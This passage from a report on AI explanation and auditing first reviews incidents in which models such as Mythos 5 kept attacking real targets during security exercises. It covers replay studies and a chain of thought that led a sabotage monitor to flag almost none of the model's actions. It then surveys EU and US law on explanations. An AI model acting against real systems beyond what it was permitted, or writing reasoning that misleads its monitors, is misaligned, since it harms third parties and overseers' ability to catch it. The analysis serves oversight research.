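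The replays gave the strongest evidence about causes. At one decision point, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. If it had acted because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have changed its actions. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

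The same method led to a different diagnosis for Claude Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, the model openly described the target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It still acted against the target in about two-thirds of replays when given further proof that the company was real. The rate fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the user gave a direct instruction. Opus 4.7's behaviour therefore depended on whether it had permission, whereas the other model hardly responded to hints that the target was real. A count of harmful actions would not have shown that a developer needed to correct a different fault in each model.

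The internal tools contributed least. One tool, which turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language, produced a "this is real" signal for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning. In 4% of the follow-up answers that denied any harm, the tool described the model as rationalising. The researchers noted that this could be innocent, since the model was writing an argument for continuing and "building a justification" may merely describe the text. They called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and said it only weakly suggested that the model's statements did not match its internal state. They trusted the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

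That preference is a little surprising, given how badly the chain of thought had misled the company in July. In an Anthropic test, it also misled an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In another of the incidents, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. An auditor can guard against both errors by judging the actions once with the reasoning and once without it.

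Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. It found no sign that they had aims beyond those tasks or had tried to hide what they had done. The researchers were fairly confident about this pattern but less sure whether Mythos 5 had been sincere. They found no single cause in its training. They relied on AI graders to classify much of the text and could not check every result by hand. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

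A later case makes belief in a simulation look like an even weaker explanation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports on an October review by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 continued even when testers repeatedly told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It often acknowledged the risk first. In replays from one point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

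These explanations came too late to prevent anything. Anthropic's audit before release had not revealed misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once the researchers had the transcripts, they knew where to look and could build tests for the same fault.

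### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors who want to prevent such incidents have to judge the risk in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that they are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour generally, and it makes further claims about the monitoring and security that would limit the damage. Explanations of a model's behaviour bear mostly on the claim about undiscovered misalignment, since a good explanation might reveal an aim that ordinary tests had missed.

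In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. Models that notice they are being tested may behave better, so the assessment could miss the faults it was designed to find.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring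 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company has since promised its evaluators. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In effect, the reviewers accepted the conclusion because of what the models could not yet do, without a convincing account of the models' goals. A bank could similarly approve a chatbot because the chatbot cannot move money. But this reasoning holds only while those limits remain, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

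## Do laws and audit standards require explanations?

Anthropic chose to let METR review its risk report, but many companies must by law account for their AI systems. People often call this duty "transparency" or "explainability", but those words cover four different obligations. A bank may have to explain a decision to the applicant. The firm that sold the bank its model may have to tell the bank how to use it. Either of them may have to keep records for the authorities or submit to an audit. A company can meet one of these obligations and breach another, as when a bank clearly explains every refusal to the applicant but keeps no logs for inspectors.

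In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refused loans.

| Rule | Duty | Who has the duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Explain a decision to the person affected | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language |
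| AI Act, Article 12 | Keep records | The developer | A system that logs events automatically |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Inform the user | The developer | Instructions, tested accuracy and known risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Inform and equip the user's staff | The developer, partly through the user | Means to interpret, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected | The user | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
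| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Submit to an audit | Very large online platforms and search engines | Access to data and premises for the auditor |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Explain a decision to the person affected | The lender | The main reasons for the refusal |

None of these rules demands a full account of a model's inner workings.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic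 involved". Lawyers long debated whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating behind the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had told her too little. The City of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, so CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose.

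An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the firm to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule over a full year, so that CK could check her own score.

The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt this list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The complexity of the system also does not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

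The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In the two-input loan example, the refused applicant would learn enough to contest the use of postcodes but would not learn where the bank's list came from.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful as well as readable, so a surrogate that closely reproduced the model's outputs would not be enough if it gave a false reason for them. Dun & Bradstreet therefore also had to explain any difference between the rating it had used and the score it had sent CK.

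It is harder to say who would catch a false explanation. The Vienna judges worried that companies could supply incorrect information if nobody could verify it, and CK could hardly have tested a short, readable account by herself. A data protection authority is better placed to check one, because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs. It could rerun the case with one input changed, as an auditor would.

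### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret exempted it from saying more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

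This procedure resembles the arrangements that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors, in which a trusted outsider sees information withheld from the public. But a judge who received a neural network in confidence would probably need an expert to test it.

### When a person signs off

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing (Article 22), which leaves an important gap. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a program that recommends which students to admit. If an employee makes the final decision, the program may fall outside the rule. The paper also describes the worry that a company could avoid the rule by having someone approve the output without reviewing it, although European data protection authorities have insisted that human involvement must be more than token.

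In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. A scoring firm can therefore owe a customer an explanation even when another company turned the customer away.

### Logs, instructions and oversight

Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring and hiring, and Annex I lists product safety laws, such as those on medical devices. In the Act, the "provider" is the developer and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system.

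*Article 12*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must include, among other things, the start and end of each use and the names of the people who verified a match. The article does not specify what a lending model's log must contain. It also does not mention keeping old versions of the model, which an auditor would need to rerun a decision.

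*Article 13*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers what a developer must tell the user. The system must be transparent enough for a user such as a bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could create risks. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". A developer whose model has no explanation feature could argue that the requirement to describe one does not apply, but would still have to show that users can interpret the output.

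*Article 14*, also from the AI Act Service Desk, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article lists "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of what may help, but it does not require that these tools be faithful to the model or that anyone test whether staff can use them to find faults. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had such a tool, but its heatmaps did not restore the accuracy they lost to biased advice.

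*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* similarly criticised the draft law in 2023 for requiring effective oversight while giving little guidance on how to achieve it. Technical standards were expected to fill in the details. The final article still leaves most of those details open.

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be checked against these requirements before they go on the market, but for most Annex III uses the developer does this check itself. The developer of the bank's model could therefore approve its own product. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessors have a role mainly in biometric systems, the only ones for which the 2026 amendments list categories of assessor.

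### Article 86 and the GDPR

The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act did not include a right to explanation. According to an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc, this was because the Commission was confident in other duties, such as testing systems in advance. That reasoning was close to the position that tests and records are enough. The final law does include a right to an explanation.

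Under Article 86 of the AI Act, in the AI Act Service Desk's version, a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the organisation bases the decision on output from a system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank leases its model from a developer, the request goes to the bank, which depends on what the developer has told it.

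Article 86 is most useful where a person makes the final decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces a recital (an explanatory passage accompanying the law) that refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, whereas the GDPR uses the word "solely". If a clerk reads the system's score before refusing a loan, the applicant may have a right under Article 86 but not under the GDPR. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the applicant the same right.

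The consumer organisation BEUC wants the AI Act's right to explanation to mean much the same as the GDPR's. It argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's reasoning about the GDPR also applies to the AI Act, because both rights exist so that people can use other rights. In its view, an explanation under Article 86 should therefore let an applicant recognise a possible breach of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, and complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

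The argument from purpose is plausible, but the wording of Article 86 is weaker than BEUC suggests. A bank might describe the "role" of its system by writing that the model produced a score and a clerk considered it. That would leave out how the model arrived at the score, which the GDPR right covers. BEUC warns that without official guidelines the Article 86 right could become a formality. An auditor with access to the test results could tell whether a developer had validated its model properly, but few applicants could tell this from a letter.

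### The dates that moved in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of this. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. Articles 12, 13 and 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III, such as lending and hiring, from 2 December 2027. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the original date as 2 August 2026. For products under Annex I, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a postponement from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

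The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the rules it did postpone. The amended text reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally already applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet.

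Under another clause, which may matter more, the AI Act will cover high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this applies to Article 86 as well. A bank that put its model into use in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Until the courts or the Commission settle these points, people refused by an existing system can rely more safely on the GDPR.

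Two other changes in the Omnibus help those who examine AI systems. It lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Auditors need such data to compare error rates between groups, or to use the method of Adler and colleagues. The Omnibus also strengthens the Commission's AI Office, which can demand explanations from the companies it supervises directly when it inspects them. If a company gives incomplete answers, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. The company owes these explanations to the office, so it can't meet this duty with a letter written for customers.

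### Audits of online platforms

Of the three EU laws, the Digital Services Act has the clearest audit duty. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the law, including its duty to assess the risks its service creates. Auditors must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row.

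The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. By contrast, an auditor under New York City's Local Law 144 may need little more than a spreadsheet of results. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor adds recommendations, and the company has a month to report what it has done about them or why it has not followed them.

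Under Article 37, an auditor can give a positive opinion without an explanation of the model. Other articles require platforms to give more limited explanations. Platforms must tell users the main parameters of their recommender systems, the programs that choose what each person sees. Under Article 40, they must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms if the Commission or the responsible national authority asks. A platform could describe all of these accurately and still not know why its neural network showed a particular video to a particular user.

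### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the law, does not let the lender say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even if its model is hard to understand.

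Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must name the factor even if she can't see what it has to do with repayment. The bank in the loan example would have to write something like "location of residence", but would not have to defend its list of postcodes in the letter. The Apple Card investigation showed that the duty to give reasons also didn't cover customers who got a card with a low limit.

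The commentary comes unusually close to specifying an explanation method. It describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to pick the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

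This largely solves the problem of the two auditors who calculated different Shapley values for the same applicant. Comparing her with someone who got the loan or with the average applicant would give postcode as a reason either way. Postcode disappeared when she was compared with a person who had neither advantage, but the commentary does not suggest that comparison. However, the commentary was written with simple points systems in mind, in which each factor has its own score. A neural network has no such scores, so a lender must first estimate them, and the estimates can be wrong.

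### Bank supervisors and model risk

Bank supervisors, by contrast, want banks to understand their models because a bad model can lose money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by competent people who are independent enough to object. Reviewers were to check whether a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

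A model's design is harder to examine if nobody can follow the model, so the guidance favoured explainable models without requiring a particular kind of explanation. It also covered cases where a bank buys a model and never sees the code. The bank was then to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others. An auditor with black-box access can run both tests.

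Supervisors can revise or withdraw the guidance without Congress's approval because it is not a statute, so a bank's auditor has to check which version is in force before citing it as a requirement. The duty to give refused applicants reasons is harder to change because it is in the Act itself.

### Standards and guidance for auditors

Auditors also work with documents that bind nobody unless a law or a contract adopts them. NIST, the American standards institute, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. An explainable system should meet four conditions:

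1. It gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. The people who receive the explanation can understand it.
3. The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
4. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a system could meet it with a false or unreadable explanation. The second and third correspond to the two requirements in Guidotti and colleagues' definition, comprehensibility and accuracy. Under the fourth, a lending model trained on salaried employees should flag an application from a fisherman with seasonal income as unfamiliar, rather than score it and then give reasons. An explanation of a single decision often leaves out such a warning. NIST set no minimum score for any of the principles, so an auditor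 who used them as criteria would first have to agree on thresholds with the client.

The public auditors who examine government departments in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020. It covers a project's management and data, and the model's development and use. It warns that developers may concentrate on a numerical measure of performance and neglect transparency, fairness and compliance with the law. Explanations are one part of the audit. An auditor would also ask who set the requirements, and whether anyone in the department understood a model that consultants had built.

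Finance offers the most direct answer to what should happen when a model cannot be explained. In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations*. The institute advises financial supervisors around the world but cannot give them orders. *Managing explanations* notes that existing rules on model risk often require explainability only indirectly, and that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate or unstable. A supervisor who applied the rules strictly might therefore keep banks from using some of their most accurate models.

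The paper would let banks use a complex model that they can explain only in part, if it performs better and they add safeguards such as closer monitoring of its performance, stronger control of its data, and human oversight. It suggests tighter limits on models that determine regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set a floor on the required capital, whatever the model's result. A floor limits the damage even if nobody discovers why the model was wrong. There is no obvious equivalent for an applicant the bank turns down, who would still need to know whether the reason was lawful.
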